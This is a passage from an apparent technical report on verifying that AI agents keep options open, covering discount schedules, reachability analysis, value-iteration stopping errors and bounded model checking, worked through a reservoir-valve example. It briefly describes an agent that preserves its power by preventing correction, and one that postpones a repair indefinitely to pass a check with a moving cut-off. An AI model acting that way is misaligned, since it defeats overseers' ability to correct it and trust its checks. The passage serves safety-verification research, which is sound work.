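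The future-task measure of Krakovna and colleagues has a similar basis. They treated $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the current task ends at each step and a new one begins in whatever state the agent has left. The new task therefore starts at step $T$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$. If the new task requires draining the reservoir, the operators can do so only when $T<D$, and the task starts too late with probability $\gamma^D$.

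For simplicity, Krakovna and colleagues considered only one later task. But operators may need to drain a reservoir many times, so the valve can still be useful after step $D$ even if the first need arrives earlier. If needs arise with probability 0.01 at every step, a seized valve leaves an average of one unmet need per 100 steps for as long as the reservoir exists.

### The delayed-specification game

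In the delayed-specification game of Turner and colleagues, a human reveals the true objective at a random time, and the agent cannot learn anything about it earlier. Suppose the human reveals it with probability $p$ at each step. Turner and colleagues proved that until then the agent does best by maximizing the reward

$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)]+p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R(s)]$$

with discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. Both expectations are over the possible true objectives $R$. The first term is the average immediate reward, and the second is what the agent could achieve from $s$ if it learned the objective now.

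They gave two reasons for a constant $p$. First, it produces a geometric distribution, which has the greatest entropy if designers know only the average waiting time, and so adds the fewest assumptions beyond that average. Second, the geometric distribution is the only memoryless one on whole steps, so the agent need not keep track of how long it has waited. Memorylessness turns a problem that is very hard to solve in general into an ordinary MDP.

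The discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$ is the product of two quantities that need separate justifications. If the human takes 100 steps on average to reveal the objective and $\gamma=0.996$, the weight after 1,000 steps is about $8\times10^{-7}$. This is the product of 0.00004, the probability that the human has still not revealed the objective, and 0.018, which expresses a preference for early reward that the waiting time does not justify.

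In their experiments, Turner and colleagues revealed the objective at step 10 of a 20-step episode rather than after a random wait. They compared an agent with an attainable-utility penalty to one without. The penalized agent scored higher on 780 of 1,000 random objectives in an environment with a movable box, but on only 493 of 1,000 in one with a pacing human.

### When a constant rate is plausible

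An engineer can begin by converting the discount factor into a time. If a step lasts an hour, $\gamma=0.99$ implies that the operators will stop needing the valve after about four days on average. For an average of 50 years, $1-\gamma$ would have to be about 0.0000023, and a loss after 1,000 steps would then keep 99.8% of its weight.

A constant rate also means that age makes no difference, so a dam that has stood for 80 years must be as likely to remain in use for another decade as a new one. A planned closure date violates this condition. The rate must not depend on the agent's behaviour either. Turner and colleagues assumed that the time of correction is independent of everything the agent does, but also warned that an agent preserving its power might prevent people from correcting it. Finally, the event that ends the process must end the need for the option. A contractor switching off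 an AI system doesn't meet this condition, because people downstream of the dam still need the valve.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, called a known constant risk a strong assumption and set out a result by Sozou on what follows without it. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which the option ceases to matter, so that $\gamma=e^{-\lambda}$. If the engineer is unsure of $\lambda$ and gives it an exponential distribution with mean $k$, the probability that the option still matters after $t$ steps is

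$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

This is hyperbolic discounting. With $k=0.01$ and $t=1{,}000$, it gives a weight of 0.091, while a rate known to be 0.01 gives 0.000045, about 2,000 times less. The longer an option continues to matter, the more likely it is that the rate is low. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) extends the calculation to gamma distributions, which give other powers of a similar expression. For any distribution with mean $k$, the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ is at least $e^{-kt}$, because $e^{-\lambda t}$ is a convex function of $\lambda$. An engineer who uses the mean rate will therefore give late losses too little weight or, at best, the right weight.

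*Stochastic Processes with Expected Stopping Time* (2021) covers the case where only the average stopping time is known. A cautious analysis then uses the worst distribution with that average, and Chatterjee and Doyen noted that the worst value can be found by checking only distributions concentrated on at most two times. If the valve in version A of the reservoir matters for 99 steps on average and $D=1{,}000$, the worst distribution gives a probability of 0.099 that it matters for exactly 1,000 steps and 0.901 that it stops mattering at once. The loss then matters with probability 0.099, compared with 0.00004 under the geometric distribution with the same average.

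This calculation is easy because the valve is lost permanently at a known step. Chatterjee and Doyen showed that for general rewards on a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices, the exact problem is equivalent to the Positivity problem, a question about powers of matrices that is not known to be decidable. They could approximate the answer to any accuracy in exponential time. For models without chance, *Graph Planning with Expected Finite Horizon* (2018) gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm, although its running-time bound grows with the 16th power of the number of states.

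Lattimore and Hutter mentioned that the discount can be avoided by representing the risk in the environment. In the reservoir model, this means adding a state in which nobody needs the valve any more. If the model enters that state with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, an undiscounted check gives $\gamma^D$ as the probability of a loss that matters. The model can also make that probability of entry depend on the dam's age or the agent's actions.

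### Weights with a finite sum

Slower schedules such as hyperbolic discounting give late losses more weight, but they cannot cover every delay. The argument against fixed checks applies to any schedule whose weights have a finite sum, because the total weight from step $K$ onwards tends to zero as $K$ grows. If the loss at any one step is at most 1, losses from step $K$ onwards contribute no more than that total weight, whether they are permanent, temporary or recurring.

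"Hyperbolic" can describe two different schedules. In Sozou's result, $1/(1+kD)$ is the total weight of a permanent loss that begins at step $D$. The weights on single steps are then the differences between successive values, which add up to 1. Lattimore and Hutter instead considered $1/(1+\kappa t)$ as the weight of step $t$ itself. Those weights sum to infinity, so every permanent loss gets an infinite penalty, however small or late it is, and the check cannot rank such losses. To keep values finite, they either raised the expression to a power above 1 or restricted the environments to ones in which rewards decay over time.

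The next table compares schedules with a finite sum. The quadratic and near-harmonic schedules adapt examples from Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) so that the weights start at step 0 and add up to 1. The last two columns give the escape delay when the penalty for an immediate loss is 15 or 150 times the agent's gain.

| Schedule | Weight of a permanent loss at step $D$ | At $D=1{,}000$ | Escape delay, 15 times | Escape delay, 150 times |
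|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma^D$ | 0.00004 | 270 | 499 |
| Quadratic | $1/(D+1)$ | 0.001 | 15 | 150 |
| Hyperbolic, $k=0.01$ | $1/(1+0.01D)$ | 0.091 | 1,401 | 14,901 |
| Near-harmonic | $\ln 2/\ln(D+2)$ | 0.10 | 32,767 | about $10^{45}$ |

At these penalties, the quadratic schedule has a shorter escape delay than the geometric one because half of its weight falls on the first step. It does better with larger penalties. In the earlier example, deterring a loss 10,000 steps away would require a penalty scale of about 20,000 under the quadratic schedule, compared with $10^{44}$ under the geometric one.

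Non-geometric schedules have another drawback if the verifier restarts them at every step. Lattimore and Hutter showed that only geometric discounting then ensures that an agent never changes its plans merely because time has passed. They described an agent that looks two steps ahead and can collect a reward that grows slightly with each step it waits. At each step it plans to collect the reward at the next one, so it never collects anything. An agent could postpone repairing a treated valve in the same way, passing a check with a moving cut-off each time because it plans to do the repair soon. Attaching the weights to fixed dates removes the inconsistency, but the weights still tend to zero as the dates get later.

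### Hutter's horizons

The effective horizon of a schedule is the number of steps that contain all but a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of its weight. For geometric discounting, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives it as $\log_\gamma\varepsilon$, rounded up. The horizon is 459 steps when $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, so a verifier that tolerates a weighted loss of 0.01 will approve any loss that begins later.

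Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, looked for a horizon suited to AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to act well in any computable environment. He observed that every geometric discount introduces an arbitrary time scale of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Power-law weights attached to fixed dates avoid a single scale because the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. He compared this with people, who at age $k$ seldom plan more than $k$ years ahead.

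Hutter favoured a "universal" discount that gives step $k$ the weight $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $k$. These weights have a finite sum, but some enormous numbers have very short programs, so the steps at those numbers have substantial weight. For any computable function $f$, adding a fixed number of bits to a program for $k$ gives a program for $f(k)$. Step $f(k)$ therefore has at least a fixed fraction of the weight of step $k$, however fast $f$ grows, so the effective horizon outgrows every computable function.

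The same property prevents a verifier from using the schedule to bound late losses in general. Suppose a program could print, for every $n$, a step $D_n$ such that less than $2^{-n}$ of the weight remains from $D_n$ onward. Then $D_n$ would have a description only slightly longer than that of $n$, so its own weight would be at least $c/n^2$ for some constant $c>0$. For large $n$ this exceeds $2^{-n}$, a contradiction. So no program can compute how far the verifier must look for every tolerance. The verifier also cannot calculate the weights exactly. It may find shorter programs through a long search and raise its estimates, but it cannot in general rule out still shorter ones. It can therefore use the estimates to prove that a weighted loss exceeds a limit, but generally not to prove that the loss stays below one.

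Removing the horizon from an agent's objective can also lead the agent to delay its reward forever. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent can take $l$ days of holiday after every $\sqrt{l}$ days of work. Over a finite life, it does best to work first and then rest. As its lifetime tends to infinity, it postpones the holiday forever and receives no reward. A safety specification can avoid this by limiting losses at all times, without requiring the agent to maximize an undiscounted total.

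### Measures that do not fade

The probability that an option is ever permanently lost gives the same weight to a loss at step 10 as to one at step 10 million, and it does not include temporary closures. If the option might also disappear in the baseline, the verifier has to compare this probability with the baseline probability to find the agent's contribution.

The worst loss at any time is the least upper bound of $\Delta_t$ over all $t$. An option that will reopen next week is still reachable for someone with unlimited time, so the verifier has to set a valuation horizon $h$ to count temporary losses. The measure then includes an outage however late it starts, but it does not distinguish a one-step outage from a permanent one.

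Because $\Delta_t$ is an average over paths, it can be small at every step even when an outage is certain, if the outage's timing is random. Suppose a treatment always causes one single-step outage, equally likely at each of the first 1,000 steps. Then $\Delta_t$ is 0.001 at each of those steps. If the verifier instead takes the worst loss on each path and then averages, it gets 1.

The long-run average is the limit of $(\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_n)/n$ as $n$ grows. It gives a permanent loss full weight and weights a recurring loss by the fraction of time it lasts. Hutter pointed out that changing finitely many terms does not affect an infinite average, so a thousand-year outage has no effect on it if someone eventually repairs the valve. Periods when the agent's course is better than the baseline can also cancel periods when it is worse.

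The average does not always exist. In an example from Hutter's 2006 paper, rewards of 1 and 0 alternate in runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. A cautious verifier would use the upper value. In a finite MDP with a policy that depends only on the present state, the average always exists. The discounted rollout average tends to this average as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and therefore gives less and less weight to any temporary loss.

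In version A with $D=1{,}000$, the valve seizes permanently, and all three measures equal 1. They differ if we change what happens from step 1,000 onwards. The table assumes that the untreated valve always works and that $h$ is one step.

| From step 1,000 | Probability of permanent loss | Worst loss at any time | Long-run average | Discounted average, $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The valve seizes permanently | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00004 |
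| It seizes, and a crew repairs it after 100 steps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| It fails on one step in every ten | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.000005 |

### Choosing a measure

If nobody could restore the option, the specification should limit the probability that it is ever lost. If people may need the option urgently, the specifier should set $h$ to the longest wait they could tolerate and limit the worst loss on each path as well. If the option is in routine use and short outages are acceptable, a limit on the long-run average loss is more suitable than a limit on the worst loss, but the specification should also keep the limit on permanent loss.

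The world model should include any real chance that the option will stop mattering, at the lowest rate the evidence supports. A discount factor in the specification is justified only as shorthand for such a rate, and only when the rate is known, constant and beyond the agent's influence. Discounting can also make learning possible, but that is no reason to think late losses matter less.

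## Computing the answer exactly on a finite model

An engineer with a complete list of a model's states and transitions does not need a horizon. A program can look up the transitions from every state in the list, including states that the system could reach only after a million steps, without simulating those steps.

### Two searches through a graph

If the specification requires an option to always stay open, a program can check this by treating the model as a graph, with an arrow from one state to another whenever some action has a positive probability of leading from the first to the second.

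A backward search marks the goal states $G$, then repeatedly marks every state with an arrow into a marked state until there is nothing left to mark. The unmarked states form $L$, where the option is already lost. A forward search then starts from the present state and follows the arrows that the agent's permitted actions can produce. If it reaches a state in $L$, the agent can lose the option by following the same route. If it runs out of new states first, the option stays open forever.

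Suppose the treated valve seizes after two steps, but a crew can free it while the access road is open. The reservoir needs to be drained only once, so it stays empty afterward.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| W: untreated valve works | W, T1, E |
| T1: treated valve works, two steps left | T2, E |
| T2: treated valve works, one step left | J, E |
| J: valve seized, road open | W, F |
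| F: valve seized, road washed away | F |
| E: reservoir empty | E |

The backward search starts at E and marks W, T1 and T2, which all have arrows into E. It then marks J, which has an arrow into W. The only arrow out of F leads back to F, so F remains unmarked and $L=\{\mathrm{F}\}$. The forward search from W reaches F through T1, T2 and J, so the agent can lose the option by treating the valve and then waiting three times. If the agent is not allowed to treat the valve, the forward search finds only W and E, and the option stays open however long the system runs.

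Each search examines every state and arrow at most once, so the running time is proportional to their total number, which is 17 in this example. If the valve seized after a million steps, the model would have about a million more states and two million more arrows. The searches would take proportionally longer but would still find the loss. Each additional option requires another backward search.

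The searches depend only on which transitions are possible, so engineers can use them without knowing how likely each transition is. In version B, the searches find that the agent can lose the option whether the chance of seizing at each step is one in a million or one in three.

The backward search also assumes that everyone cooperates in using the option. If the agent could stop the operators from opening the valve, the verifier should mark only the states from which the operators can succeed whatever the agent does. That makes the problem a two-player game. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a common file format for verification tools, lists PRISM-games, a program for such games, among the tools that support the format.

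### Equations for the probability of loss

Checking a specification with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ requires the probability of ever entering $L$. Once the backward search has found $L$, a program can compute this probability by solving a system of equations with one unknown for each state.

If the agent's policy is known, each state has fixed probabilities $p_\pi(s'\mid s)$ for the next one, and the model becomes a Markov chain. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this construction to check policies that consist of a language model. Let $x(s)$ be the probability of ever entering $L$ from $s$. It is 1 in $L$ and 0 wherever the policy has no route to $L$. In every other state it is the average of the probabilities at the next step:

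$$x(s)=\sum_{s'}p_\pi(s'\mid s)\,x(s').$$

These linear equations have exactly one solution. If the policy uses memory, the state must include the contents of that memory.

In version B, let $r$ be the probability of loss for a treated valve that is still at risk. Seizure and replacement each have probability $p$ at the next step, so

$$r=p\cdot 1+p\cdot 0+(1-2p)\,r.$$

The solution is $r=1/2$ for any positive $p$ up to one half. Solving one equation gives the eventual probability, however long the wait.

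When the agent's policy is unknown, a cautious verifier needs the highest probability of loss that any policy could produce. This is the smallest non-negative solution of

$$x(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s')\quad\text{for } s\notin L,\qquad x(s)=1\quad\text{for } s\in L.$$

A program can find it with a linear program, which minimizes or maximizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities:

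$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimize}\quad &\sum_s x(s)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & x(s)\ge\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s')\quad\text{for every } s\notin L \text{ and every action } a,\\ & x(s)=1 \text{ for } s\in L,\qquad x(s)\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

Any $x$ that satisfies the inequalities is an upper bound on the probability of loss under every policy. Minimizing the sum lowers the bound to the maximum probability of loss over all policies.

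The lowest probability of loss shows whether any policy could meet the specification. To find it, the program needs the set $Z$ of states from which some policy is certain to avoid $L$. It starts with all states outside $L$ and repeatedly deletes any state where every action risks leaving the remaining set. What is left is $Z$. It then solves

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximize}\quad &\sum_s x(s)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & x(s)\le\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s')\quad\text{for every } s\notin L\cup Z \text{ and every action } a,\\ & x(s)=1 \text{ for } s\in L,\qquad x(s)=0 \text{ for } s\in Z.\end{aligned}$$

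If the agent in version B starts with an untreated valve, the highest probability of loss is $1/2$, which it reaches by applying the treatment. The lowest is 0, because it can leave the valve alone.

Under this definition of $L$, a one-in-a-million chance of draining the reservoir still counts as an open option. A specifier who finds this too lax can set a threshold for $V_G(s)$, the best chance of reaching the goal from $s$. The minimizing program computes $V_G(s)$ when $G$ replaces $L$. The specifier then treats every state with $V_G(s)$ below the threshold as a loss and computes the chance of entering one. However, this kind of loss need not be permanent.

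These programs treat loss as an event. They do not check whether $\Delta_t\le\delta$ at every moment, because that is not a reachability question.

### Stopping too early

*The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) notes that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, while the more popular algorithms generally need exponential time in the worst case. Even so, engineers rarely use the exact methods on large models. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues, 2018) explains that even polynomial algorithms can be too slow at practical sizes. Another exact method, policy iteration, solves the linear equations for one policy, improves the policy and repeats. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) found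 exact policy iteration viable only for small problems, because the time needed to solve the equations by elimination grows with the cube of the number of states.

Most tools use value iteration instead because it is faster and scales better, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021). The program sets $x$ to 1 in $L$ and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly replaces every $x(s)$ with the right-hand side of its equation. After $i$ of these sweeps, $x(s)$ is the highest probability of entering $L$ within $i$ steps. Value iteration is therefore a finite-horizon check whose horizon grows by one step with each sweep, and the stopping rule determines the final horizon.

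The usual rule is to stop when values barely change between sweeps. In version B, the first sweep raises the probability of loss from 0 to 0.000001. With a threshold of $10^{-6}$, a common default, the program may stop there. If the change must be strictly below the threshold, the program stops after the second sweep and reports about 0.000002, while the true probability is 0.5. A rule based on relative change gets closer but still stops too early, reporting $1/3$ after about 549,000 sweeps.

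Established tools have made this kind of error. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm, two widely used model checkers, on a small MDP with a true value of 0.75. Both returned 0.7248 with the precision threshold set to $10^{-6}$. Tightening the threshold to $10^{-8}$ gave 0.7497, which is still off by about 0.0003, far more than the threshold suggests. In *Optimistic Value Iteration*, Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) pointed out that the threshold has no formal relation to the size of the final error. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), researchers had found a reliable stopping rule for reachability only a few years earlier.

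The computed values rise towards the true probability of option loss, so stopping early understates it. A verifier checking that probability against a limit may then approve an unsafe system.

### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration corrects this by running a second calculation from above. In every state whose probability is not yet known, the lower value starts at 0 and the upper value at 1. Both calculations use the same equations, and the true value always lies between the lower and upper values. The program stops when the gap is less than $2\varepsilon$ and returns the midpoint, which is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. $\varepsilon$ is the precision of the calculation, not the tolerance in the specification.

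In version B, the bounds after $k$ sweeps are

$$\tfrac12-\tfrac12(1-2p)^k\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2p)^k.$$

With $p=10^{-6}$ and a precision of $10^{-6}$, the two bounds are close enough after about 6.6 million sweeps. A verifier can often stop sooner. If the specification allows a 1% chance of loss, the lower bound exceeds that limit after about 10,100 sweeps, and the verifier can then reject the treatment. On the example where PRISM and Storm had returned 0.7248, interval iteration gave the right answer in both tools after roughly 300,000 iterations.

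The upper values can get stuck if a policy is able to linger. Suppose the agent in version B may leave an untreated valve alone for as long as it likes before applying the treatment. If $u$ is the highest probability of loss from the untreated state and $r$ the probability after treatment, the equation is

$$u=\max(u,r).$$

With $r=1/2$, every $u$ from $1/2$ to 1 satisfies it. The true value is $1/2$, because waiting never causes a loss. But the upper value starts at 1 and stays there, since each sweep sets it to the maximum of 1 and $r$.

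To avoid this, the program finds end components. These are sets of states, with some of their actions, in which a policy can stay forever and move from any state to any other. It merges each one into a single state and keeps only the actions that lead out. In the example, this removes the action of waiting and leaves the equation $u=r$, so the bounds can meet. If an end component does not include $L$ and no action leads out of it, the probability of loss there is 0. Merging doesn't change the highest probability of reaching $L$, but Hartmanns and Kaminski noted that rebuilding the model needs extra memory.

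### Sound and optimistic value iteration

Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration uses the lower values to calculate an upper bound on what remains. For a Markov chain, let $x_k(s)$ be the probability of entering $L$ within $k$ steps, and $y_k(s)$ the probability that the outcome is still undecided after $k$ steps. Let $m$ be the highest true probability of loss in any undecided state. In the state where it occurs,

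$$m\le x_k+y_k\,m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\le\frac{x_k}{1-y_k}.$$

Similar reasoning gives a lower bound. Taking the minimum and maximum over all undecided states $z$, the algorithm obtains

$$x_k(s)+y_k(s)\min_z\frac{x_k(z)}{1-y_k(z)}\;\le\;x(s)\;\le\;x_k(s)+y_k(s)\max_z\frac{x_k(z)}{1-y_k(z)}.$$

These bounds apply once $y_k(z)$ is below 1 in every undecided state. They can cover the whole tail after step $k$ because the calculation uses the transitions out of every undecided state. Version B has only one undecided state. After one sweep, $x_1=p$ and $y_1=1-2p$, so the ratio is $p/(2p)=1/2$ and both bounds equal the exact answer.

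MDPs require more care, because the policy that looks best over $k$ steps may not be best in the long run. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, the ratio after two sweeps would have given an upper bound of 0.29, below the true maximum probability of 0.5. Their algorithm also calculates how low the assumed bound can go before another action might become better. In the example this limit was 0.75, so the algorithm kept that as its upper bound.

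The method needed fewer iterations than interval iteration in almost all of the 130 combinations of models and properties tested, and it was about 20% faster on average. The tests used a precision of $10^{-6}$.

Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration runs ordinary value iteration until it appears to have converged, then guesses an upper bound by adding a small margin. If one more sweep does not raise the guess in any state, the guess is a true upper bound. Otherwise, the program tightens the stopping threshold and tries again. In version B, it would first stop at 0.000002 and guess 0.000003. The next sweep would raise this to 0.000004, so the program would reject the guess.

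The test remains valid without merging end components, but a guess may then move towards a wrong solution of the equations. The method is not guaranteed to finish, although it did on all 94 benchmark instances that Hartmanns and Kaminski tried. Plain value iteration gave some incorrect results on those instances. Optimistic value iteration usually took less than 50% longer than plain value iteration and, where reference results existed, was always correct to the requested precision. Under default settings, interval, sound and optimistic value iteration were about equally fast at computing reachability probabilities. When all three started from the same simplified models, optimistic value iteration was faster on all but six instances.

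The table shows what each basic algorithm would do on version B with a precision of $10^{-6}$ and, for the optimistic method, an absolute margin. A tool that first uses algebra to solve loops at a single state would avoid the difficulty here, but longer loops can also cause it.

| Method | Sweeps | Reported probability of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, absolute change | 2 | 0.000002 |
| Value iteration, relative change | about 549,000 | 0.333 |
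| Interval iteration | about 6.6 million | 0.5 |
| Optimistic value iteration | about 6.6 million | 0.5 |
| Sound value iteration | 1 | 0.5 |

Optimistic value iteration has no advantage over interval iteration in this case, because no guess can succeed until the lower value is within the allowed margin of the true value. It is designed for the more common models on which ordinary value iteration converges quickly. In their 2026 guide, Hartmanns and colleagues concluded that value iteration, including its optimistic form, is a sensible default but that other algorithms are better in specific settings. For a safety limit, an engineer should explicitly select a method with guaranteed bounds.

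### Why a cut-off can make the problem harder

In the worst case, a cut-off makes the computation harder. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that deciding whether a given action is the best first move when the process stops after $H$ steps is EXPTIME-complete if the input gives $H$ in binary. This means the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists. The paper also shows that maximizing the probability of reaching a target within $H$ steps is at least this hard. Without the cut-off, linear programming solves the reachability problem in polynomial time.

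If the horizon $H$ is written in binary, a horizon of about a billion steps takes only 30 digits. Value iteration needs one sweep per step, so its running time can be exponential in the length of the input. If $H$ is at most polynomial in the size of the model, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

A deadline makes the problem harder because the action most likely to cause loss can depend on how much time is left. Suppose one treatment has a 30% chance of making the valve seize at the next step and otherwise makes it permanently safe, while another is certain to make it seize after ten steps. To find the highest probability of loss within $H$ steps, the verifier has to assume the slow treatment when at least ten steps remain and the fast one when fewer remain. In larger models, the worst-case action can keep changing as the deadline approaches. Without a deadline, one fixed action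 per state is enough, and in this example it is always the slow treatment.

Exact numbers can also become very long. If a probability halves at every step, writing it exactly after a billion steps takes about a billion binary digits. Balaji and colleagues explained that this growth prevents a straightforward version of value iteration from running in little memory.

The result concerns exact best choices with very long horizons. For a horizon of 1,000 steps, a program needs only 1,000 sweeps. If the policy is fixed and depends only on the present state, a program can also approximate the answer by repeatedly squaring the table of transition probabilities. Thirty squarings cover more than a billion steps.

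Discounting has a computational cost of its own when the factor is close to 1. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) gives a worst-case number of value-iteration sweeps proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies this expression by 200. The undiscounted linear program has no such factor.

### The number of states

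All these running times depend on the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. Thirty valves, each either working or not, give $2^{30}$ states, about a billion. Recording delays adds more states. If each of ten treated valves has a counter with 1,000 values for the time since treatment, the model has $10^{30}$ states, although an engineer could describe it in a few lines.

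Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that current probabilistic model checkers very often list every state and transition in memory, so the practical limit on model size depends on the computer's memory. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) used Storm 1.13.0 with a memory limit of 16 GiB. If each transition takes 8 bytes for its probability and 8 for the number of the next state, 16 GiB holds about a billion transitions and nothing else. Adding ten yes-or-no variables to the model would multiply the memory needed by about 1,000.

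Building the model can be the main obstacle. Hartmanns and Kaminski tried to enlarge several benchmark models until value iteration took more than a second, but their computer ran out of its 8 GB of memory first.

Tools can shrink the problem when a model has a regular structure. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a children's board game in which players collect four kinds of fruit before a raven arrives. The model has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions. A decision diagram, which stores repeated patterns only once, represented the transitions with 946 nodes, and merging states that behave identically reduced the number of states by 95%. Such savings depend on the model and the property being checked. Relative reachability treats every state as a separate option, so an exact check of the full game would need 22,469 backward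 searches, or up to 1.5 billion steps in total.

Ashok and colleagues described another approach, which simulates paths and updates guaranteed lower and upper bounds only in the states it visits. An unvisited state keeps an upper bound of 1, so the method does not assume that an unexplored tail is safe. The method can be slow when the important event comes late. For example, a communication protocol may fail only after several unlikely errors in a row and otherwise return to its starting state. Almost every simulation eventually reaches the failure, but each may take a very long time. They therefore added a search tree that lets later simulations start closer to the failure. On models too large for value iteration, the combined methods handled a wider range of cases than simulation alone.

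Partial exploration helps most when a small part of the model determines the answer. If too many states matter, a verifier can sometimes avoid listing them by checking a formula over the model's variables that bounds the probability of loss.

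## Finding a horizon or discount that suffices for one model

An engineer who can list every state of a model can solve for the probability of loss directly. Some verification tools examine only the first $H$ steps, either because the list of states would not fit in memory or because the tool works by running the model forward. The engineer then has to know whether $H$ is large enough. A sufficient $H$ always exists for a known finite model, but how large $H$ must be depends on whether the specification forbids every possible loss or only limits the probability of one.

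### Completeness thresholds

Bounded model checking is a look-ahead method that hardware designers use to find errors in circuits. The program writes a formula in yes-or-no variables that has a solution exactly when some path of at most $k$ steps violates the specification. If the specification is never to enter $L$, the set of states from which nobody can reach the goal any more, the formula is

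$$I(s_0)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1}T(s_i,s_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{i=0}^{k}(s_i\in L).$$

Here $I$ is true of the starting state and $T$ is true of two states if the model can move from the first to the second in one step. A solver searches for a path that makes the formula true. If there is none, the program increases $k$ and searches again.

Bounded model checking almost entirely replaced checking with decision diagrams in the hardware industry within three or four years of its introduction, according to Bundala, Ouaknine and Worrell in *On the Magnitude of Completeness Thresholds in Bounded Model Checking*. But a search that finds no error up to step $k$ does not exclude an error at step $k+1$. To exclude later errors, the engineer needs a sufficient horizon, called a completeness threshold in model checking. *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* (Clarke, Kroening and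 colleagues, 2005) defines it as a number such that if no path up to that length violates the specification, no path of any length does.

Every finite model has a horizon that suffices for checking it. If the model satisfies the specification, a horizon of zero is enough. Otherwise, the horizon must be at least the length of the shortest violation. Finding the smallest sufficient horizon is therefore at least as hard as answering the original question, so engineers use a larger one that they can obtain from the structure of the graph.

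The simplest sufficient horizon is $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of states. If any path leads from the starting state into $L$, a shortest such path visits each state at most once, because cutting out the steps between two visits to the same state would give a shorter path. It therefore has at most $n-1$ steps. So if no path enters $L$ within $n-1$ steps, none ever does.

The same argument applies to the valuation horizon $h$, the number of steps the check allows for using the option. If the operators have any chance of reaching the goal from a state, they have some chance of reaching it within $n-1$ steps. So setting both $H$ and $h$ to $n-1$ is enough for a specification that forbids any chance of loss. In version A of the reservoir, this threshold grows with the onset delay $D$, as the number of states does.

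### Diameter and recurrence diameter

A model's diameter is the greatest shortest-path distance from one reachable state to another. For a search from the starting state, the distance to the farthest reachable state is already a sufficient horizon. The recurrence diameter is the length of the longest path that never repeats a state, and it is at least the diameter and at most $n-1$.

The recurrence diameter can be far larger than the diameter. If the agent in the thirty-valve system can break or repair any one valve at each step, it can get from any of the $2^{30}$ states to any other in at most 30 steps, so a 30-step search covers the whole model. But the recurrence diameter is $2^{30}-1$, because the agent can also go through all the states one by one without repeating any.

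Even so, the recurrence diameter is often easier to work with. Testing it only requires a solver to check whether there is a path of $k$ steps that repeats no state. Testing the diameter requires checking whether every state within $k+1$ steps of another is also within $k$ steps of it. This condition combines "for every" with "there is", which ordinary solvers cannot handle directly. Clarke and colleagues reduced the size of the formula for the recurrence diameter from about $k^2$ to about $k\log k$.

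A program can also decide when to stop while it searches. Oshman's *An Automata-Theoretic Dynamic Completeness Criterion for Bounded Model-Checking* describes tests that look for the beginning of a violation. For option loss, the test checks whether any $k$-step path from the starting state stays outside $L$ and never repeats a state. If no such path exists and the program has found no shorter violation, it can stop. The proof of any such shortcut is worth checking, since Oshman pointed out that an extra condition meant to make one published test stop earlier also made it unsound.

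Some specifications allow outages but require the valve to work again eventually. Only an infinite path can violate this, by entering a loop on which the valve never works. In *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, Clarke, Kroening and colleagues gave a threshold for all specifications of this general type. They combined the model with a small automaton that tracks violations. If a violation exists, the search can reach a suitable state in the combined graph within $d_I$ steps, the distance from the start to the farthest state, and return to it within $d$ steps, the graph's diameter. Searching $d_I+d$ steps is therefore enough. Bundala and colleagues proved that the thresholds for specifications about finite paths grow either linearly or exponentially in the recurrence diameter of the original model.

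In the worst case, a complete search can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables. The threshold can be exponential in that number, which makes the formula exponentially long, and solving the formula can take time exponential in its length. Standard model checking takes only singly exponential time. Clarke and colleagues explained that engineers still use the bounded method because errors often lie at shallow depths.

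### Ten heads in a row

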